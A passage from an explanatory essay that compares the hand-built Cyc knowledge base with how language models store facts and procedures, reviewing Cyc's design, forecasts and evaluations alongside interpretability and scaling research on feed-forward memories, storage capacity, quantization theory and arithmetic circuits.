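To find such facts, the staff read ordinary sentences and asked what the writer had expected the reader to know. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of someone leading a horse into a barn while "its head was still wet". "Its" must refer to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. If the word were "roof" instead of "head", "its" would refer to the barn. The staff then made each fact as general as they could while keeping it usually true. "Horses have heads" became "animals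 have heads", and "different horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts".

They wrote the result in CycL, a logical language. "People love their children" becomes:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

The symbol ∀ stands for "for every", ∧ for "and", and ⇒ for "implies", so the line means that each person loves their children. CycL can also express statements about other statements and about what people believe or want.

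One general assertion can replace many specific ones, as the grandmother rule did. Writing a separate rule for each pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, such as that no moose is a mouse, would take about 100 million rules. The team gave Cyc the biological classification and a single rule to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. For this reason Lenat called the number of assertions a "red herring".

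At first, Cyc used numerical certainty factors, as MYCIN did. The numbers became unmanageable when dozens of people were making them up for hundreds of thousands of rules, because a difference in the fourth or fifth decimal place could decide which rule won. The team replaced most of the numbers with assertions that are true by default, and with some assertions that one default is less likely than another.

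### Keeping contradictions apart

A large set of defaults will contain contradictions, and in ordinary logic a single contradiction lets a program prove anything. Cyc deals with this by placing each assertion in one or more contexts, each with its own list of assumptions. For example, "You can usually see people's noses" belongs to a context that assumes, among other things, adequate light, while "You cannot see anything" belongs to the context of total darkness.

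When the engine takes an assertion from one context into another, it adds any assumptions the two don't share. In the dark context, the assertion about noses becomes "if there is adequate light, you can usually see people's noses", which contradicts nothing there. In the same way, Cyc can name several Jedi in its *Star Wars* context and answer that there are none in the real world. By 2023, Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

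Some rules still conflict within a context. Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, but in Lenat and Marcus's example most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc finds an argument for each language and gives more weight to the argument for Basque, because the rule about Vitoria is more specific.

### How Cyc answers a question

Lenat and Marcus work through the question of whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The engine assumes that the person is *not* smiling and looks for a contradiction. It combines two statements at a time, filling in their variables so that they match. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

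1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves the daughter.
2. Someone who sees an event knows who is doing what, so the person knows that the daughter is walking.
3. She has never walked before, and a first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
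5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling, which contradicts the assumption.

Combining statements in this way works the same regardless of what they are about. The steps also serve as an explanation, which a user can read along with the source of each assertion.

The argument for the conclusion is strong but isn't a proof, because each premise is only usually true. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time. Cyc also searches for opposing arguments, which offers some protection against this.

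### How one engine became more than 1,100

According to Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Lenat at first thought the main problem was how to search for correct inferences. This search became severely difficult because CycL, Cyc's logical language, can express so much, and general proof gets harder as a language becomes more expressive. Most developers limit the language to keep their programs fast, but Lenat's team kept CycL expressive and gave up completeness, the guarantee of finding every conclusion that follows.

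The team also stored knowledge in several formats. An assertion in CycL might have copies in other forms that suited faster, specialised reasoners. Cyc had 20 such reasoners by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Here are some of the jobs they did:

- **Chains of relations.** Asked whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover might have to follow dozens of "is located in" links. A specialised reasoner looks up the answer in a table that Cyc worked out beforehand.
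- **Equations.** One reasoner solves *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, and another applies the quadratic formula.
- **Chemistry.** Another reasoner recognises a chemical equation that needs balancing and runs an algorithm for that task.

For each question, Cyc runs the most efficient reasoner that can make progress, and repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of time. The general theorem prover was the last resort. Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. About ten years before the 2023 paper, the team switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

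This was in effect an ablation of Cyc's most general piece of machinery, and it did no harm. But the prover got only the questions that every other reasoner had failed to answer, so the result doesn't prove that general operations are useless. The reasoner for chains of relations is also fairly general, since it handles places, parts and ancestors.

When Cyc got the right answers too slowly, the team showed its chain of reasoning to people who could do the task quickly and asked how they avoided all those steps. The team often turned the answer into a new reasoner. An expert's knowledge could therefore change Cyc's engine, whereas in MYCIN it changed only the rules.

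That makes it hard to separate knowledge from machinery. The quadratic formula is knowledge if it is written as an assertion in CycL, but machinery if it is written as a procedure. The table of locations, conversely, replaces inference with stored answers. Cyc's engine has many pieces, some of them tied to one subject, which is how *knowledge* should look according to the breadth view.

Former employees have gone further in anonymous posts on the forum Hacker News, claiming that algorithms hand-written for particular projects produced much of what Cyc's managers attributed to general inference. Nobody outside the company can check this.

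### Forty years of forecasts

Cyc moved to its own company, Cycorp, in 1995. The table compares the state of the project with what its builders expected.

| Year | State of Cyc | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Work under way for a year | 30,000 encyclopedia articles encoded by 1993 |
| 1989 | 0.1% of common sense, by the team's estimate | Enough knowledge to learn by reading by 1995 |
| 1995 | About 1 million assertions, 100 person-years | Learning by reading and discovery within about ten years |
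| 2001 | About 1.4 million assertions | 100 million assertions by 2007, as many as a typical person knows |
| 2015 | About 15 million assertions | "Pump" 95% primed |
| 2023 | Tens of millions of assertions, 2,000 person-years | Language models might help Cyc read |

Cyc never started learning on its own by reading. Lenat and Marcus report that software had sped up the work, but people still checked every axiom by hand. The main obstacle was turning English into CycL. In 1994 the team reported that Cyc could parse the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. In 2006 a system translated English sentences into CycL and had Cyc check the results, but human reviewers still judged only about half of them correct.

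In *Cyc*, Liu puts the project's totals at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and estimates that an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and $0.70 after 2015. The drop is consistent with Lenat's prediction that knowledge would get easier to add as Cyc grew. But many of the later assertions probably came from customers' business rules, which are easier to write in logic than common sense is.

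Cycorp did reasonably well as a business. In 2016 Lenat described Cyc as more or less done, and a new company, Lucid, set out to sell it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could type a request for patients with a certain infection after a certain operation. Lenat later said that the clinic's project needed about 120,000 new assertions, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries were already in Cyc. If that figure is right, it is the best evidence that knowledge written for general purposes was useful in a specialist field. But the figure comes from the company, and it doesn't show how many of the reused assertions the answers needed.

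### Testing Cyc

Outsiders rarely got to test Cyc. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, did so in 1994, when it had roughly half a million rules. The team had recently cut the number by three-quarters by removing redundant ones. Finney (2001), a mailing-list message, summarises Pratt's report. Cyc contained the fact that bread is food, but not that bread isn't a drink, or even that food and drink are normally different things. It had facts about hunger and starvation, but no link between them. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes, and it lacked the fact that the sky is blue.

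Pratt hardly used the list of questions he had prepared, because they were too hard for Cyc. He later told Stanford Magazine that Cyc's reasoning and knowledge had fallen short of what was advertised. The visit was short, but it exposed informative gaps in Cyc's knowledge. A single assertion that nothing is both food and drink would have fixed its answer about bread, and the same answer about rice and cheese. Without that assertion, the inference engine had no basis for deriving the correct answers.

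Cyc did much better in a Pentagon test in July 1998. Its team and about a dozen others each received 300 pages of technical material to enter into their systems, which then had to answer complicated questions about strategy. Cycorp reported that Cyc scored higher than all the other systems combined. Finney points out that this tested how well a system combines facts that people have just entered, which is different from common sense.

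In Project Halo, Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid Cycorp and two other teams, from SRI International and Ontoprise, to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The systems then had to answer new questions, and explain their answers, in the style of the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which American high-school students take for university credit. *Project Halo* (Friedland et al., 2004) reports that all three systems performed about as well as the median human candidate, and that the encoding cost roughly $10,000 per page.

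At that price, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million. Cycorp's system didn't outscore the other two, although it was the only one that could draw on Cyc's store of common sense. For this kind of chemistry, 70 well-encoded pages and a suitable engine were apparently enough without it.

Allen also founded the Allen Institute for AI, whose program Aristo answered multiple-choice questions from New York State's science exams. In 2016, the best entry in a public competition on eighth-grade science scored just under 60%. Clark and colleagues report in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) that Aristo scored over 90% on the eighth-grade questions and over 83% on the twelfth-grade ones, excluding questions with diagrams. Aristo combined several methods, including some hand-built reasoning, but most of the improvement came from language models trained first on large amounts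 of text and then on exam questions.

The two examinations aren't comparable, because Halo's chemistry was harder and its systems had to explain their answers, while Aristo only had to pick an option. Cost is a better comparison. Specialists had to be paid to encode each page added to Halo, whereas a language model's training text can be extended by a page for almost nothing. Current language models also write explanations and answer far harder questions than Aristo's.

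### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Cyc

In 2008, Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on Overcoming Bias whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Yudkowsky wrote that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had since been "wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson commented that Lenat had a theory behind Cyc, and that Yudkowsky ought to explain what was wrong with it.

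Yudkowsky replied with a list of his essays. In one of them, *Artificial Addition* (2007), he imagines engineers who don't understand addition and build a calculator by entering sums one at a time, such as 7 + 6 = 13. They argue about how many sums it needs, but they need to know how addition works. His point is close to Levesque's contrast between the huge Book A and the short Book B.

Hanson then argued in his own post that anyone who admired EURISKO that much should take seriously the lesson its builder drew from it. In the comments, Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing all its English names with random strings and seeing what it could still do. He thought this would show that Cyc knew almost nothing about the real world. Hanson replied that the same change would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation.

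The test is less damaging than it seems. If Cyc's symbols had random names, its engine would draw the same conclusions, though people could no longer read them. A language model also represents its tokens with arbitrary numbers. If engineers shuffled those numbers before training, the model would learn just as well, because it learns from how tokens occur together. So arbitrary symbols can't have been Cyc's problem, though it may have had too few connections between them.

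Hanson was right that a broadly competent system would need to know a lot. His claim that architecture is overrated is harder to judge, because language models improved through the transformer architecture as well as through more text and computing power. He was wrong about where the knowledge would come from. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought. He also expected AIs to be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing, though one commenter said he couldn't take that for granted. Language models learned directly from ordinary writing, and the leading developers did not build them on Cyc.

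Yudkowsky was right that Cyc would not lead to general intelligence, but his alternative has done less well. He thought AI researchers needed to understand the principles that generate knowledge, and he preferred methods based on probability theory to Cyc's kind of logic. The developers of language models understood how to train a network, but not how the trained network would reason. It may have learned something like the principle of addition or a very large number of partial rules, and we can't tell which from the models' success alone.

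### Why Cyc fell short

The simplest explanation for Cyc's shortcomings is that it had too little knowledge, and Pratt's visit supports this. Lenat and Marcus concede that the knowledge base is often "not deep and broad enough". Lenat put a typical person's knowledge at 100 million assertions, and Cyc had about a third as many after 40 years. Language models have learned from far more text than anyone could encode by hand, so their success fits this explanation. But they also differ from Cyc in many other ways, so their success doesn't show that Cyc would have worked with ten times as many assertions.

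Language models give much stronger support to the diagnosis that Cyc failed because it couldn't learn. A model starts training with random weights and no handwritten knowledge, and it learns language and common sense together. That refutes Lenat's argument that a program needs hand-coded common sense before it can learn from text. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi et al., 2019) reports about 90% accuracy on a standard set of puzzles like the sentences about the police and the demonstrators, but suggests that models could solve some of them through accidental patterns in the wording. Lenat may still have been right that learning gets easier the more one knows.

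Another possibility is that Cyc's knowledge had the wrong form. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, raised this in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), a response to Lenat and Feigenbaum. He accepted that intelligence takes a lot of knowledge, but thought Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone from that broad idea to a detailed engineering plan without answering the hard questions in between. These included whether all knowledge can be put into explicit statements, and whether a statement's meaning depends on how someone uses it and on the situation. An encyclopedia is useful because its readers already understand the world it describes, and Smith doubted that more entries would supply that understanding.

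To encode the statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings, Lenat and colleagues had to choose among six meanings. The wings might be small compared with, for example, a metre stick, the wings of most water birds, or the grebe's own body. They chose small relative to the body, by the standards of water birds. A human reader hardly notices this choice, but someone at Cyc had to make it for every such statement.

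Language models suggest that Smith was partly right. Their vectors for words change with the surrounding text, so nobody has to choose among six meanings beforehand. But Smith also thought that understanding depends on taking part in the world, and models have gained a great deal of competence from text alone. Their success also doesn't show that logical statements were the problem, because nobody had a comparable amount of knowledge in logical form to test against the models.

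Lenat and Marcus defended explicit reasoning in July 2023, a month before Lenat died. They complained that language models produce answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct. In their example, ChatGPT answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. Current models rarely make such mistakes, so the example is weak evidence now.

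Their better argument is that a causal explanation has intermediate steps to test, which a bare correlation lacks. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc took statistical links between mutations and diseases, many of them spurious, and looked for a chain of causes behind each one. One chain led from a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. It also implied that the patient should have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the patient records.

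They recommended combining the two approaches. Cyc's team had asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to translate an English question about touching a blue object in Paris into CycL, and the result mistakenly had the date touching the object. They still thought that correcting such drafts might be easier than getting Cyc to translate English by itself.

The remaining diagnosis is that Cyc's inference was inadequate. The general prover's million timeouts are direct evidence of this, and Lenat and Marcus admit that Cyc is often not fast enough. We can't judge from language models how much this mattered, because transformers differ from Cyc in everything else as well as in inference. They would have succeeded even if Cyc's reasoners had been good enough and had lacked only facts.

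As in the experiment suggested for INTERNIST-I, a language model could write a billion CycL assertions for Cyc's existing reasoners. If Cyc then became broadly competent, its main problem would have been too little knowledge. If it stayed narrow, the problem would be the form of the knowledge or the inference. The opposite experiment, which keeps a language model's reasoning but replaces its knowledge with Cyc's, is much harder. Anyone with access can empty Cyc's database of assertions, but a language model's facts are somewhere in the same weights that do its processing.

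## What a language model stores

Researchers have traced many of the facts that language models store to particular parts of the network. Much of this work concerns the feed-forward layers, which contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights.

### How a neuron can act as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, start from the observation that a feed-forward layer does almost the same arithmetic as a key-value memory, a lookup table in which each entry has a key to match and a value to return. A neuron's incoming weights are its key, *k*, and its outgoing weights are its value, *v*. If *x* is the vector at some position in the text, the layer computes

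output = f(*x* · *k*₁) *v*₁ + f(*x* · *k*₂) *v*₂ + …

with one term for each neuron. The product *x* · *k* measures how well the vector matches the key, and f turns negative matches into zero, so a neuron that doesn't match adds nothing.

To find out what the keys match, the researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model. For each neuron, they collected the 25 passages that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the pattern was often just a shared last word. For example, one neuron responded to passages ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, the pattern was more often a topic, such as television shows.

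The values were harder to interpret. One of the clearest cases is close to a simple rule. The neuron's value favours the word "each", and 68% of the 50 passages that activate the neuron most continue with "each". Even in the upper layers, the word that a neuron's value favoured most matched the next word of its top passage for only about 3.5% of neurons. That is far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing, but it shows that the connection is usually weak.

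Neurons also work in large groups. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. A feed-forward layer is more like INTERNIST-I, which added up points from many findings, than MYCIN, in which one rule often settled a conclusion.

This fits the breadth view that a model consists of many narrow parts, although those parts are often not single neurons. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised layer in which one feature, "Michael Jordan", directly adds the facts associated with him. Real models represent far more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition, so each feature is spread over many neurons.

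### From a name to an answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed facts through two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 sentences for each that the model completed correctly. Given "Beats Music is owned by", for example, the model predicts "Apple". It typically gets there in three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers add information about the subject at the last token of its name. By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 words that this vector most strongly suggests are associated with the subject. For "Iron Man" they include "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor".
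2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the final position, where the model has to predict the next token.
3. In higher layers, attention uses the relation to pick "Apple" out of everything the model has gathered about Beats Music.

The researchers tested this account by blocking attention between chosen positions. When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45% and had the most effect in earlier layers.

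The third step, which retrieves the fact, is only partly a general operation. The researchers found this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions. The attention heads responsible (separate units within the attention part of a layer) often encoded particular pairs of subjects and attributes in their weights. The model's storage and retrieval therefore overlap, unlike MYCIN's rules and engine.

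The location of the facts also depends on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that GPT and LLaMA models store facts mainly in early feed-forward layers, while Qwen-based models also store many in early attention layers.

### How much a model can hold

Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so naming one of 100 equally likely university subjects takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

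Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. Because they chose the details at random, they could calculate exactly how much information the biographies contained. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers that training sets). When each fact appeared only 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Removing the feed-forward layers made almost no difference to capacity after 1,000 appearances, but reduced it by a factor of more than 1.5 after 100. Attention can evidently store facts too, though it may take longer to learn them.

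*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) instead used random strings of tokens, which contain no regularities to learn, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in a similar experiment with random labels. The last column of the table applies each figure to a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

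| Source | What the models stored | Bits per parameter | Bits in a 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 14 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 7 billion |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 | 25 billion |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 | 5.5 billion |

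The capacity measurements on invented or random data all used models much smaller than 7 billion parameters, so the last column is an extrapolation. It also assumes good training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when the model encountered each fact 100 times. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

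Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a less optimistic calculation, in which memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

### Comparing a model with Cyc

Each invented person has six independently chosen attributes, such as a birth date and an employer, which together contain 47.6 bits, or about 8 bits per fact. If we ignore the bits needed to store the names, 14 billion bits would hold about 1.8 billion such facts, roughly 60 times as many as Cyc's 30 million assertions.

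This exaggerates the difference, because an assertion in Cyc is usually a bigger unit. Suppose an average assertion has ten symbols, each chosen from a million possible terms. Each symbol takes about 20 bits, so an assertion takes about 200 bits and Cyc's whole knowledge base takes about 6 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters could hold it.

Even this doesn't make the two comparable, because bits measure the length of a description, not how much follows from it. One invented person's birthday implies nothing about anyone else's, whereas Cyc's single rule about biological groups took the place of about 100 million separate statements. A model could use a capacity of 14 billion bits for isolated facts, general rules or procedures, and the measurement would be the same.

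A model can store a fact without being able to use it. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on a single fixed wording of each biography could recite the text but answer almost no questions about it.

Limited capacity may even encourage generalisation. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised passages until they were full, and only then got better at predicting new text. One explanation is that a full model has to share information between examples, much as the grandmother rule is useful only when a program has many kinds of question to answer. This pressure is strong in real models. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of that. Even compressed, the text would be far too large to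 fit.

These measurements show that even a small model can store a very large number of simple facts and rules, so language model competence could be mostly broad learned knowledge. They are also evidence against the idea that models mostly retrieve memorised passages.

### Why learning more skills could produce smooth progress

A language model's loss measures its prediction error, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. As developers make models larger and train them on more data, the average loss falls smoothly along a power law, so it is roughly proportional to model size raised to a fixed negative power. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain this curve with an idea close to the breadth view. They suppose that a model learns a long list of separate items, called quanta. A quantum might retrieve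 a fact or carry out an algorithm, and a model has either learned it or not.

They make two further assumptions, that models learn the most frequently used quanta first and that frequency of use follows a power law. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. Let the probability that a prediction needs the *k*th quantum be *p*ₖ = *c* × *k*^−(α+1). The exponent α is positive, and *c* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
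2. Assume that each prediction needs exactly one quantum. Its loss is *b* if the model hasn't learned that quantum and a lower value, *a*, if it has.
3. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta still has the extra loss *b* − *a* whenever a prediction needs a later one. Its average loss is therefore *a* + (*b* − *a*) × (*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …).
4. For large *n*, the sum in brackets is close to the integral of *c* × *k*^−(α+1) from *n* to infinity, which is (*c*/α) × *n*^−α.

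So the avoidable part of the loss falls as *n*^−α. For example, if α = 1, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, then *p*ₖ is 0.608/*k*², so 61% of predictions need the first quantum, 15% the second and 7% the third.

| Quanta learned | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 |
| 20 | 0.030 |
| 40 | 0.015 |
| 80 | 0.008 |

Each doubling of the number of quanta roughly halves the loss. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, doubling the size of the model doubles the number of quanta it can store. Data are a tighter constraint. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, learning twice as many takes four times as much data, because the additional quanta appear less often in the data.

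Real progress is much slower. For the Pythia family of models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083. At that rate, doubling the number of quanta reduces the avoidable loss by less than 6%, and halving that loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta. If the theory is right, much of what a larger model gains is a huge number of rarely used items.

### Testing the quantization model

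Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial task that met their assumptions. It had 500 subtasks, and in each one a network had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. Small networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, but the average loss over all of them followed a smooth power law.

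To test the theory on language, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would have changed the model's weights in similar ways. In one group, the tokens continued a numbered sequence. If the groups are quanta, their sizes should fall off with rank at a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, which they regard as compatible with the theory because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But this is weak support, because the test can't distinguish between slopes with very different implications. Halving the avoidable loss would take 4,200 times as many quanta at the predicted slope, but 18 times as many at the measured slope, which implies an α of 0.24.

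Later work gives the theory mixed support. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. For training, it proposes a "Domino" model instead, in which the time to learn *n* skills can grow in proportion to *n*. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent when some build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence for and against the theory. Splitting the loss by type of example reveals sudden improvements that the average hides, as the theory predicts. But models also tend to learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, so frequency alone does not determine the order in which models learn skills.

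There are also rival explanations of the same curves:

- **Crowded representations.** In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the loss comes from packing many features into too few dimensions. With strong superposition, it follows something close to a power law whatever the features' frequencies.
- **The statistics of language.** *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the curves from the growth of vocabulary and information in longer and longer texts. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) also predicts the effect of more data from measurable properties of language, without adjustable parameters.

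Smooth scaling is poor evidence for the breadth view because several mechanisms would produce it. Even if the quantization model is correct, a quantum can be an algorithm as well as a fact, and the most frequently used quanta might be general operations that every subject relies on. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the theory to argue for better machinery, on the grounds that an architecture capable of a wider range of computations should learn the many separate tasks in language more efficiently.

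### How far word statistics predict a model's behaviour

If models relied on very simple regularities, a few statistics about words should predict their output. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested this on more than 1,400 snapshots of models during training. They tried to predict the probability a model gave a word from how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. To rule out memorised sentences, they used only sentences absent from the models' training data.

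At their best, the three statistics explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the log probabilities, depending on the model. This peak came early in training, when the models were still mostly reproducing word frequencies. The fit then got worse, especially in the largest models, while those models improved on standard tests. After the first few steps of training, the statistics always explained at least half of the variation.

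That is strong evidence that simple statistics shape what models write, but weaker evidence about what makes them competent. Much of the variation between words arises because common words are likelier than rare ones. But to get a sum right, a model may have to choose between "260" and "220", which are about equally common. The statistics also fit the best-performing models worst, which suggests that competence depends heavily on what the statistics leave out.

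### Removing the weights used for memorised text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, ran an ablation that bears more directly on the two views. Their method uses curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. Suppose a model uses one direction only to recite a particular software licence. Changing the weights in that direction ruins the recitation but hardly affects other text, so the curvature averaged over many documents is low. The average is higher for a direction that many kinds of text depend on.

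Researchers split the feed-forward weights of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, into components and ranked them by average curvature. They then deleted the low-curvature components in three of the model's 32 layers and tested it again.

| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
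| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities changed by only a few points. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before, up to 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

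Storage alone can't easily explain this pattern. Logical reasoning still worked without components that recitation depended on, so it must rely mainly on other weights, which appear to be used for many kinds of text. Comparing answers from memory with answers from a supplied text is especially useful because the supplied text contains the necessary facts. Arithmetic, however, behaved more like factual recall than like logic.

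One reason for caution is that the edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Another is that the experiment damaged recall and spared logic, but nobody damaged logic while sparing recall, which would be stronger evidence that the two are separate. Merullo and colleagues also note that a low-curvature component might be part of a precise and sophisticated method for arithmetic instead of a memorised sum. Shared weights could also contain thousands of widely useful rules, so the result supports reuse more clearly than a small number of mechanisms.

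### Which documents a model learned its answers from

Researchers can also study what a model has stored by tracing its answers back to its training text. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line between two points. They then estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of each response. They used a mathematical approximation because retraining the model without each document would have taken far too much computation.

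The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, it appeared for 7.4% with the smaller model and none with the larger, even though the researchers found some of the answers, or steps towards them, elsewhere in the same 5 million documents.

The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to demonstrate a method. For slopes, they included program code and worked problems that used the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that had different numbers, whereas the documents that helped with factual questions mostly differed from one question to the next. Each document also had less influence per unit of information in the answer on mathematical questions than on factual ones.

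The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the documents they did find were obviously relevant, which supports their view. But the questions were easy, and harder reasoning may work differently.

These results are evidence against the version of the breadth view in which models look up stored answers, but they are compatible with a version in which the stored knowledge includes procedures. A model that learns the slope formula from web pages has acquired knowledge in the ordinary sense, just as Cyc did when its team gave it the quadratic formula. The reuse was also mostly limited to one type of problem. Documents that helped with slopes generally did not help with linear equations in the same way, although computer code was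 influential for all the mathematical tasks. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) similarly finds that training on different kinds of procedure improves different reasoning skills. A model could become broadly competent by learning a great many such methods.

A model still has to substitute the right numbers for x₁ and y₁. It could do this the same way for slopes, equations and tax returns, and attention is an obvious candidate for the mechanism. Ruis and colleagues measured influence only through the feed-forward weights and treated attention as fixed, so their study can't show whether the models learned one way of filling in the numbers for all formulas or a separate way for each.

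## Answers assembled from many simple rules: arithmetic and board games

Once a model has put the right numbers into a formula, it still has to do the arithmetic. There are a million ways to add two whole numbers below 1,000, and storing each answer would take about 11 bits. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store them all in less than a thousandth of its capacity. A model could therefore do short sums with a table of answers, a general procedure like the one in Levesque's Book B, or something in between.

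### Finding the neurons that do arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the circuit (the set of connected parts) that language models use for simple arithmetic. They studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, focusing on Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers. The problems were short, such as "226 − 68 =", and each number was a single token.

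Their main method was activation patching, which means running a model on one input while giving one of its parts the activation it had on another input. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and record the output of every part.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but replace the output of one attention head or feed-forward layer with the recorded one.
3. Measure how far the probability of 158, the right answer, falls and how far the probability of 38 rises.

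If the probabilities change a lot, the part matters. In Llama3-8B, only a few attention heads mattered, and they copied the two numbers and the operation sign to the final position. The feed-forward layers then produced the answer. From about halfway through the network, a simple classifier could identify the answer from the activations at the final position.

The researchers tested the circuit by replacing all activations outside it with their averages. Doing this to the whole model lowers the right answer's score, and leaving the circuit intact prevented 96% of that drop. The 96% is not the share of problems the circuit got right, because another number can still score higher than the right answer.

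A high score required only 200 neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the total. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it.

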